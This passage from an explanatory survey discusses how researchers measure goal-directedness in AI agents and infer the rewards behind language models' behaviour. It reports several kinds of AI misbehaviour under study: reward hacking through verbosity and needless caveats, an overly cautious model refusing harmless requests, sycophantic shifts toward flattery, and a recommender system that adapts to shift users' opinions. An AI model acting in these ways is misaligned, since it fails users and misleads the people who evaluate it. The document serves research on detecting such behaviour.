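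Changing the sign of the utility function doesn't affect the score either. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −log 2, and a mouse that does as badly as possible scores as high as one that does as well as possible. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistently terrible results are as unlikely to be an accident as excellent ones. They add that anyone who prefers a signed score can make it negative whenever the system does worse than chance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that is signed in this way.

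If the utility function is unknown, the observer tries a family of possible functions and takes the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues let the observer choose which variables the goal may depend on, but they exclude the system's own actions because every deterministic policy would get the maximum score if utility could depend on them. For the same reason, they think measuring how far a language model is directed at the text it outputs would not be very informative.

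Leaving out the actions doesn't fully solve the problem, because states can reveal actions. In the corridor, a mouse that paces between cells 1 and 2 forever gets the maximum score for a utility function that gives 1 for each visit to either cell. The mouse may want to visit these cells, or it may be stuck in a loop.

The comparison with chance also can't distinguish a goal from a habit unless the situation varies. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that goes right out of habit scores 0.69, the same as one that looks for the cheese. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, where the cheese may be on either side, the habitual mouse finds it half the time, so its score for cheese is 0.

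### Tests in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the squares between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for every other square. The researchers computed one score for this reward and another for the best utility function they could find with a small neural network.

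In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy but sometimes moved at random. As the proportion of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008 and the score with the network fell from 26.1 to 0.09. Both scores should fall, because a nearly random agent doesn't appear to pursue any goal.

The second experiment made the goal easier to reach by extending it from one square to as many as four. The agent followed an optimal policy for each version.

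| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score with the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward generally falls as the goal gets larger, although four squares scored slightly higher than three. More policies do well when the goal is large, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. If the mouse would find cheese whichever way it went, reaching the cheese would be no evidence at all. The scores with the network stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares fits its path just as well, and fewer policies would satisfy it.

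The network could in principle have found the true reward, so it should never score lower than the true reward does, yet for the one-square goal it averaged 34.3 against 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues explain that training may stop at a solution that isn't the best one, so the method gives only a lower bound.

The scores of 37.8 and 2.4 are far apart, although the first belongs to an optimal agent and the second to one that moves at random only 10% of the time. This is probably because the model assigns low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward. An agent that errs as often beside the cliff as elsewhere fits the true reward only if β is low, and the model then predicts almost random behaviour everywhere. If this is right, the score depends both on how strongly the system pursues its goal and on whether it makes the kind of mistakes that the model predicts.

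### What the score depends on

The observer's choice of variables can completely change the result. A researcher may suspect that a content recommendation system is trying to influence its users' preferences, but not know in what direction. The researcher could test every utility function over those preferences, but the system may still get a misleadingly low score if its goal involves something that nobody measured. The score can also depend on how finely the observer divides the possible outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that the system has none.

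A score also holds only for the situations in which the observer computed it. The CoinRun agent would have scored well for reaching the coin in training, but not after the coins had moved. Even two almost identical policies can score very differently, since one different choice at the start may lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring a system after deliberately changing its surroundings might separate its true goals from those that were only correlated with them, but they leave this to later work.

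The method requires running other policies in the same environment to find out what they would achieve, so recordings of behaviour aren't enough. The calculation may be impossible in environments with very many states. The experiments used CliffWorld, which has only 40 squares, so they don't show how the method would perform on a modern AI system.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

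Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness. They argue partly against MacDermott and colleagues' definition, using three variations on the mouse-and-cheese example. In each, they say, random behaviour becomes indistinguishable from pursuing the goal. The table shows the measure's results.

| Variation | Score | Reason |
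|---|---|---|
| The grid contains no cheese | 0 | Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese |
| A stone replaces the mouse | 0 | The stone has only one option |
| A black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes | 0 | Every policy has the same expected utility |

From the first case, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They concede in a footnote that the score is 0, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The behaviours are equal, but this is because none of them provides any evidence of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the stone may cause no difficulty, but they are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's moves do lead to different states. The definition still gives 0, because when all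 policies do equally well, the most random of them is the uniform one, which predicts no better than chance.

These cases show that the measure doesn't distinguish wanting something from being able to get it. A mouse that craves cheese but can't smell it scores no higher than one that doesn't care. Likewise, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent's moves became less optimal on larger grids with more obstacles, which might reflect a lack of skill rather than a weaker goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* compares an agent's results with what its capabilities would allow, and Rajcic and Søgaard agree that this could in theory help with such cases.

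Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese today, or just an end to its hunger. An observer could test some of these by changing the cheese, but some more detailed goal will always fit all the tests so far. One of MacDermott and colleagues' own theorems supports the point. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer one, its score for the nearer outcome is at least as high. An agent directed at the state of the world next week must therefore also appear directed at its state tomorrow. This helps an observer who can't wait a week, but it means the highest score doesn't identify what the agent ultimately wants.

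Another example puts two mice in the same grid. Each can smell the cheese and observe what the other decides, and both move at once. Each decision then depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual calculation fails. Game theory methods can handle such loops, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer can avoid the loop by holding one mouse's policy fixed and treating that mouse as part of the other's environment. This works if the policy is in fact fixed, but not if the mice keep adapting to each other, as people and AI systems do. The example shows that the method doesn't work in every case, but it doesn't show that goal-directedness isn't objective.

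Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different means, and a mouse searching for cheese may represent only something yellow. To test the idea, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to sort points into two groups, but the points came from different distributions. They then trained other classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

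The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The weights fix everything a network does, so they must contain the difference between two networks that behave differently. An observer could find it by running each network on points from both tasks and seeing which points it sorts correctly. The failure shows that these classifiers couldn't detect the difference from a list of weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' design might be to blame. Researchers who look for goals inside a network also usually examine its activity as it runs rather than its raw weights. These networks only sorted points, and it is doubtful whether a system that never acts has a goal. A study of mice that Rajcic and Søgaard cite is more relevant. It found that the animals' brains track progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing the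 goal itself.

Their general argument doesn't depend on the experiment. If people attribute goals because it helps them predict, and several attributions can predict equally well, then a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that a similar claim by Abel and colleagues would make agency a property of the observer's perspective. In *True Believers*, Dennett describes a similar disagreement about beliefs. One view treats having a belief as a fact about what is inside a person, like having a virus, while the other treats it as a matter of interpretation, like having style.

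As with reference frames, a measure can depend on an observer's choices without being arbitrary. Observers who choose the same variables, environment and family of goals will compute the same score for the 80% mouse, so the score is objective in that sense. It is not objective in the stronger sense that Rajcic and Søgaard have in mind, which would require the mouse to have one degree of goal-directedness regardless of what observers chose to measure. Orseau and colleagues call their own probability subjective because it depends on the observer's weights.

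Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures, provided researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions hold. To judge whether an AI system is safe, they prefer to watch how it behaves in realistic simulations with other agents, and to look for signs such as persistence without first attributing a goal. But an observer who sees a system persist would still have to say what it is trying to bring about, and so would again have to decide how finely to specify the goal. They also concede that people may later use AI systems in ways that no current simulation includes.

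## Testing agency by changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The measures described so far use only what a system actually does, while this definition also depends on what it would do in other circumstances. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

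Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices could wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, because it uses only the rock's actual effect. The comparison also gives little evidence either way when a system makes a single choice between two options, since no goal is much shorter to state than "goes right".

### Ordinary variables and mechanisms

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. Because the floor is icy, the mouse reaches the side it chose only with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Getting the cheese is worth 1.

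A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first, with all the others held fixed, changes the second. Here the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each of these three variables a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism is p for the position, q for getting the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for the choice.

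The difference is easiest to see if the mouse repeats the task many times. If an experimenter picks the mouse up in one run and puts it on the left, they have changed an ordinary variable. Replacing the ice for all runs, then waiting until the mouse has stopped learning, changes a mechanism. The mouse can adapt to the new ice but not to the one-off interference.

### Which response marks a decision

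Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. The discovery algorithm changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the others change. It then cuts some of the links between ordinary variables and repeats the test.

| What the experimenter does | Does the mouse's rule change? |
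|---|---|
| Moves the cheese, so that q falls to 0.1 | Yes, because going left now succeeds 70% of the time |
| Changes the ice, so that p falls to 0.25 | Yes, for the same reason |
| Makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, then changes the ice | No |
| Makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, then moves the cheese | No |

The mouse's choice counts as a decision because the rule behind it responds to the odds of finding cheese, but only while the choice affects whether the mouse gets any. Getting the cheese counts as a utility, meaning something the mouse wants for its own sake, because the rule responds to those odds even though nothing further depends on the cheese. The mouse's position is not a utility, because the mouse adapts to the ice only as long as its position affects whether it eats.

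Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm correctly identifies decisions and utilities under several assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change, and an agent with equally good options must always pick the same one, so that its rule changes only when there is a reason. The experimenter must also be able to set each mechanism freely and make the agents aware of it. Different agents need separate utilities, which rules out assistance games, in which a robot tries to maximize a human's reward. In those games, the algorithm assigns the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent.

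### Thermostats, frozen policies and retraining

The verdict on a simple system depends on whether the observer includes the process that made it.

| System | What changes | Response | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | Still turns it on when the room is cold | No |
| Thermostat and its designers | The same, and the designers know | They build a different thermostat | Yes |
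| Trained policy with frozen weights | Its actions have different effects | Usually none | Usually not |
| The process that trained the policy | The same | Produces a different policy | Yes |

Kenton and colleagues recommend including the creation process when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it. But including it can change which goal the test finds. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin after the coin was moved, while training on levels with the coin in random places produced agents that went for it. The training process therefore adapts to the position of the coin, and the test would identify the coin as that process's utility. This only recovers the training reward, which the developers already knew, and doesn't show whether the finished agent pursues the coin or the end of the level.

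Adaptation through retraining can still matter for safety. Some researchers proposed having a content recommendation system maximize the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the click data would change, which would change the model and then the system's policy. The whole process therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, even if no part of the system was meant to.

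The relevant question for a system already in use is whether it can adapt without retraining. If its operators block a harmful shortcut it has been using, a policy that can't adapt will keep trying that shortcut, while one that can may look for another. A policy with frozen weights could be of either kind. The planning mouse in the corridor turned left as soon as it knew that the cheese had moved, although nobody had changed its program, and a language model can read a notice that a tool now works differently. The devaluation test used on animals also tests for immediate adaptation, since it gives no feedback after the food loses its value.

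### Who decides what is a mechanism?

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that the paper never says what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, a mouse sees the cheese before it moves, and the cheese's position affects both the mouse's move and whether the mouse gets the cheese. If a researcher labels the position a mechanism, the mouse adapts to a mechanism and the algorithm finds an agent. If the researcher calls it an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, and adds no mechanisms, the algorithm finds no agent, even though the mouse and the arrows are the same.

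A defender can reply that the algorithm requires a mechanism for every ordinary variable, so a graph without any is unfinished and is not evidence that there is no agent. To finish it, the researcher would have to find out what the mouse does when, for example, the cheese starts to appear on the side opposite its smell. A mouse that can learn would change its rule, unlike one with a fixed reflex. Considering repeated runs also helps the researcher choose the labels, because a mechanism is then whatever stays the same across runs for long enough that the system could learn about it.

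This answers much of the objection, but the researcher still has to decide how long a run lasts. A mouse that changes direction halfway down the corridor may have adapted to a new mechanism if a run is one step, but has only followed its rule if a run is a whole day. The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds it, and it reads correctly or not. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and without the reading, it becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues accept that these roles depend on the choice of variables. Each verdict is reasonable for the question that its graph represents, but the researcher has to choose the variables before judging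 whether something is an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test gives only a yes or a no and is hard to apply in practice. Their score avoids both problems, but it measures behaviour in a single range of situations, so it can miss the failures to adapt that the causal test is designed to detect.

### Finding what an agent believes

The mouse on the ice changes its rule only if it is aware that the ice has changed. It could find a new rule by trial and error without understanding why the rule works, but to switch correctly as soon as it hears about the change, it must already know how its choices, the ice and the cheese are related. Richens and Everitt (2024) formalize this idea in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proving that an agent that stays close to optimal under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model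 of that environment. The model is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent has a small regret, meaning a small loss compared with the best policy, the possible error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to the regret.

The proof uses a series of gambles to find the odds at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a lamp affects where a machine puts some cheese, and an observer wants to know what a mouse believes about this effect. The mouse gets a reward of 1 if it goes to the side with the cheese.

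1. The observer switches the lamp on. The mouse goes right, so it must think the cheese is more likely to be there.
2. She then tells the mouse that she will leave the cheese where the machine puts it with probability q, and otherwise place it on the left herself.
3. She lowers q from 1 until the mouse switches to the left.

Let P be the probability that the machine puts the cheese on the right when the lamp is on. Going right succeeds with probability qP, and going left with probability 1 − qP. These are equal when q = 1/(2P), so if the mouse switches at q = 0.625, it acts as if P were 0.8. The observer then repeats the procedure with the lamp off. If the mouse now switches at about q = 0.83, it acts as if the probability with the lamp off were 0.6, so it treats the lamp as having an effect. Because the observer sets the lamp herself, the results concern what the lamp causes and not merely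 what tends to happen when it is on.

A mouse with false beliefs would sometimes choose the direction with the lower chance of cheese. If the true P is 0.8 but the mouse thinks it is 0.9, it switches only at 0.56. Just above that point it still goes right, which gives it a 44% chance of cheese instead of 56%. If its choices never reduce its chance of cheese by more than 5 percentage points, it must switch between 0.59 and 0.66, so its implied belief must lie between 0.76 and 0.84. The observer uses known utilities to infer the odds the mouse believes, whereas Von Neumann and Morgenstern used similar gambles with known odds to measure utilities.

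The theorem holds for almost all decision problems that meet its conditions, but the conditions are demanding:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine how good the decision was. This fits a program that diagnoses diseases, but not a robot or a mouse in a corridor. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can do without this condition.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
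- The agent does well under every mixture of changes to individual variables, including variables it can't see, when it knows what has changed.
- The observer knows the agent's utility function.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to keep making good decisions she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms. Few if any real systems cope with every possible change of this kind. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes still has to know part of the causal model.

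### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the condition that decisions don't affect the environment. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses its actions accordingly. The number of steps in the longest such sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it achieves every goal up to depth n at least 90% as often as the best agent could. Anyone who has such an agent's policy can then work out the probability P of any transition in its environment, with an error of at most

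√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the ice, where P is 0.75, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101 gives an error of at most 0.065. An agent that does a tenth as well as the best possible agent, but on goals of depth 1,001, gives about the same limit. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if its goals are long. Rare transitions are an exception, because the error can be large compared with a small P.

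The proof again works by giving the agent choices, this time through goals it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, the observer could ask the mouse to try going right ten times and to use its first move to bet on how many attempts will succeed. If it prefers "at least 8" to "at most 7" but "at most 8" to "at least 9", and it bets well, the probability of success must be between about 0.74 and 0.84. More attempts narrow the range. Richens and colleagues also prove that no method can extract a useful model from an agent that cares only about its very next step, because such an agent has to know which action is more likely to work but not how likely.

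Planning infers a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model, and Richens and colleagues infer a model from a policy and a goal. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the model cannot determine either from the policy alone, since a mouse that walks to an empty cell may like empty cells or may believe that the cheese is there. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent competently pursues whatever goal it receives.

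The claim also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, that the agent sees the whole state and that the agent's choices are not random. Every state must be reachable from every other. The corridor doesn't meet this last condition, because a run stops when the agent reaches either end. Neither does chess, because captured pieces don't return. A simulated robot that can carry out many instructions in a small, fully visible building would come close to meeting all these conditions. Language models that act on written instructions fit the idea of an agent with many goals, but they usually see only part of their surroundings, choose partly at random and work on websites that change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to some of these conditions. In experiments, Richens and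 colleagues also found that their method could recover an accurate model from agents that fell well short of the required competence.

Both theorems show that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the world. They don't imply that the system has a separate model or that it plans, since an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would contain the same information. So a sufficiently general learner trained by a model-free method can contain a model of its world even though nobody built one in. The mouse with stored values isn't general enough, because its table covers only one goal.

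## Inferring the goals of language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers and train it further by reinforcement learning. Several groups have tried to infer the reward or goal behind the finished model's behaviour.

### Text as a decision process

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes writing as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The transition adds that token to the text, and the episode ends when the model writes a stop token or reaches a length limit. The policy is the model's probability for each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token responses, so a neural network has to replace the small table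 used in the corridor example.

The reward usually comes only at the end. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Its score for a finished response is the reward. For maths and code, the grader can be a program instead. Developers usually also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, so training maximizes

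E[R(x, y)] − α × (KL divergence of the trained model from π₀)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and α sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the maximum causal entropy model, except that the agent pays for departing from π₀ instead of earning a bonus for acting at random.

When a model uses tools, it writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. The next state then depends on the world as well as on the model's choice. The process is only partially observable because the text shows only part of that world. For example, a file may have changed since the model last read it. An early mistake can spoil a result many steps later, and the reward may depend on what the model has done to the world, such as whether a program now works.

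Results such as whether a program passes its tests are better variables for measuring a language model's goals than the model's own text. That text consists of past actions, which MacDermott and colleagues' measure excludes. Suppose a model has memorized one 100-token answer and always gives it. A utility function that rewards exactly this text predicts every token, so the model would score 100 × log 50,000, or about 1,082, compared with 0.69 for the mouse that always finds the cheese. If the utility function could depend only on whether a program passes its tests, the model would have to affect that result to get a high score.

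### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. It raises the probability of each demonstrated token given the text before it. Li and colleagues prove that this imitation is also a form of IRL.

In the corridor, eight of ten recorded runs went to the cheese, so maximum entropy IRL gave the cheese a reward of log 4. A program that merely copied the frequencies would produce the same probabilities without expressing them as a reward.

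For text, suppose the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model with an entropy weight of 1 and no discounting. The log-probability of a token is then its action value minus the value of the text so far. The action value is the token's reward plus the value of the text that results, so

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

When we add this up over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, as they did in potential shaping. The value at the end is 0, which leaves

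log-probability of the response = total reward − V(s₀)

Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the left side over the demonstrations. Maximum entropy IRL maximizes the right side, because the value of the prompt, V(s₀), is the logarithm of Z, the sum that makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Li and colleagues state their theorem for inverse soft Q-learning, an IRL method that searches directly for action values because they determine both the reward and the policy.

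The proof assumes that each token only extends the text, that later rewards are not discounted, and that the method has no penalty favouring some rewards over others. The last assumption matters most for inferring goals. Without such a penalty, the method accepts any reward that reproduces the demonstrations, including the log-probabilities themselves. That reward describes a model that merely prefers some tokens to others, just as Cao and colleagues' formula allows a reward under which the mouse has no interest in cheese.

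The theorem therefore does little to weaken the distinction between imitators and reward-maximizers. Any policy that gives every action some probability, even a habit, can be described as maximizing a reward, so the description is not evidence of a goal. By Butlin's test, neither training on ordinary text nor supervised fine-tuning makes a model an agent. An imitator may still have goals, because a network that predicts what people with goals will write may come to represent those goals.

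Li and colleagues also put the recovered reward to practical use. They reward each token by how much its log-probability rose during the second half of fine-tuning:

r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

The subtraction is needed because log-probabilities are never positive, so a model rewarded with them alone can get a higher total reward by stopping early. If every token has a probability of one half, the total is −6.9 for ten tokens and −13.9 for twenty. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a correct calculation of overtime pay to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens hardly changed.

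They then used this reward to further train four fine-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. On three sets of prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, the new models won 55% to 67% of comparisons with the fine-tuned ones. Models trained without the subtraction won only 40% to 51%. The gain doesn't follow from the theorem, because an agent that followed the maximum causal entropy model with log-probabilities as its reward would only reproduce the fine-tuned model. The extra training probably helps by pushing the model further in the same direction as fine-tuning did.

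Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the recovered reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. But their proof requires a penalty strong enough to single out one reward, and the equivalence with fine-tuning does not include such a penalty. For a new prompt, the recovered reward is calculated from the outputs of the fine-tuned network and its earlier version, so it does not help predict anything about the model's behaviour that running the model would not show.

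### Recovering the reward used in RLHF

Researchers can use RLHF to check IRL because they know the reward they trained the model on. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The reward was higher when a classifier judged the response less toxic. To recover this reward, they trained a linear layer on top of a frozen language model to score non-toxic texts above toxic ones, with an extra penalty for misordering them.

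In a test on 500 sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards classified 84.2% correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. New models trained on the recovered rewards wrote about as little toxic text as those trained on the original reward.

These results are weaker evidence about the models' goals than they look. Joselowitz and colleagues used non-toxic texts to represent the model after RLHF and toxic texts to represent it before, so they had already sorted the examples by the quality they hoped to recover. A classifier trained on the same texts might do as well without any information about the model. The results for the larger model are some reason to suspect this. RLHF lowered its probability of a toxic completion only from 23.7% to 22.2% on a standard set of prompts, yet the reward recovered for it was more accurate than the one recovered for the smaller model.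 But accuracy fell to 50% for a version of the smaller model whose RLHF had gone badly, so the model's outputs do make some difference.

The method also produced many rewards that fit. Over sixty rounds of training, Joselowitz and colleagues obtained sixty versions of the reward for the smaller model. They compared eight that classified text about equally well and found that some mainly penalized toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. They see this as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but an observer who wants to know what the model pursues faces the usual problem of partial identifiability.

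The main experiments covered only toxicity, and the two models are tiny by current standards. Joselowitz and colleagues edited sentences to see how the recovered reward changed, and adding toxic words generally lowered it. This tests whether the reward detects toxicity, but not whether it predicts what the language model would write in an unfamiliar situation.

### Comparing a model before and after training

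Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, avoid sorting the examples by quality. They use only responses sampled from the model before and after RLHF. With the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

The reward of a response is therefore α times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

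Suppose a model answers a prompt warmly 10% of the time and curtly otherwise, and training raises the share of warm answers to 40%. Warm answers are now 4 times as likely as before and curt ones two thirds as likely, so the reward for a warm answer exceeds the reward for a curt one by α log 6, or about 1.79α. The trained model still gives mostly curt answers. So this method recovers what training changed, but would miss a goal the model already had.

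To estimate the reward without knowing these probabilities, Beigi and colleagues give a network one response from the trained model and four from the starting model, and train it to identify the trained model's response. The starting probabilities and Z cancel out, and the scores that best identify that response are the rewards. For example, if a warm answer's reward is log 6 higher than a curt answer's, guessing that the warm one of the pair came from the trained model is right six times out of seven.

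The ground truth came from five known reward models, each used to train a separate copy of Llama-2-7B. The table compares the recovered rewards with the originals. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both rank all responses in the same order. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred a new model trained on the recovered reward to the model trained on the original. A value of 50% would mean no difference.

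| Original reward model | Rank correlation | Agreement on which of two responses is better | Win rate of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The paper's introduction claims a correlation of at least 0.89 in every case, but 0.89 is the highest of the five correlations. The recovery is still good, and it used no information about the original rewards.

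Beigi and colleagues then looked for reward hacking by splitting each recovered reward into contributions from separate features. To do this they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They flagged the features that raised the reward unusually strongly on a few hundred responses already known to be hacks. In a model that had learned to earn reward by writing at length, they found 22 such features, for habits such as repeating a point or adding needless caveats. Given one hacked and one ordinary response, the flagged features scored the hacked one higher 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of hack. The original reward and simple rules, such as checking the length, did so 58% to 79% of the time.

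In an overly cautious model, training against the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% without making it answer more harmful ones. This is some evidence that the features were connected to the behaviour. However, they belong to the recovered reward network, so they don't show how the language model itself produces its output. The method also needs examples of the hack, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against hacks nobody has anticipated.

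None of their tests checks whether a recovered reward predicts behaviour in new situations. They counted a recovered reward as correct if it matched the one used in training, and by that standard a reward for coins would have been correct for the CoinRun agent. Suppose that in nearly all of a language model's training prompts, the longer answer was also the more accurate one. A reward for length and a reward for accuracy would then both match the training reward well. Researchers would need prompts where the shorter answer is more accurate to find out which reward predicts the model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which changed what OpenAI's o3 believed about its grader, come closer to such a test.

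### Balancing honesty and kindness

Another way to limit the possible rewards is to start with goals that psychologists have found useful for explaining people. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, use a model of polite speech from 2020. In a typical story, someone asks what the speaker thought of a cake. The story gives the speaker's real opinion, from one star to five, and the language model chooses one of eight descriptions for the speaker to give, such as "not amazing". The probability of a description u is proportional to exp(βU(u)), where

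U(u) = ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u)

The first term measures how well the listener could work out the real opinion, and the second measures how good the description would make the listener feel. The third measures how well the speaker gives the impression of striking a certain balance φ between the two, where φ runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. This is a Boltzmann-rational model with three features, so finding the weights that best explain a set of answers is a small IRL problem.

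Murthy and colleagues fitted the model to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. φ was about 0.23 higher when the systems had a small budget for reasoning before they answered than when they had none, so they came across as more concerned with information. When the prompt asked for answers that make someone feel good, φ fell sharply, the weight on appearances rose, and the weight on being informative fell. Murthy and colleagues had expected sycophantic systems to show this pattern. People given similar instructions in the original study shifted much less.

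They also tracked two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, during preference training. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and their final values seemed to depend more on the starting model than on the feedback data or algorithm. Part of the balance between honesty and kindness was therefore in place before this training, so comparing the model before and after it would not reveal that part.

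Murthy and colleagues tested the fitted weights by predicting answers they had left out of the fitting. The average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights chosen at random. Random weights are easy to beat, and the answers left out came from the same kinds of stories and prompts as the rest. The weights also changed a good deal with the prompt, so predicting behaviour under a new prompt would first require knowing how that prompt changes them. Murthy and colleagues add that the goals that best describe a language model may not be on a list made for people.

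### Measuring whether a model uses its abilities

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* starts from the other end, by giving a model a goal and measuring how fully the model uses its abilities to reach it. The score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the highest possible tower from two of four blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and making full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm. If the model averages 16.4 cm, its score is (16.4 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.7. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

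The researchers estimated each model's abilities from separate, smaller tasks. For the tower, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block from noisy readings and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem highest.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest tower of two | Estimating a height |
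| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Build the two towers as well, although some actions go wrong and irrelevant text appears | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights at the start | All of the above |

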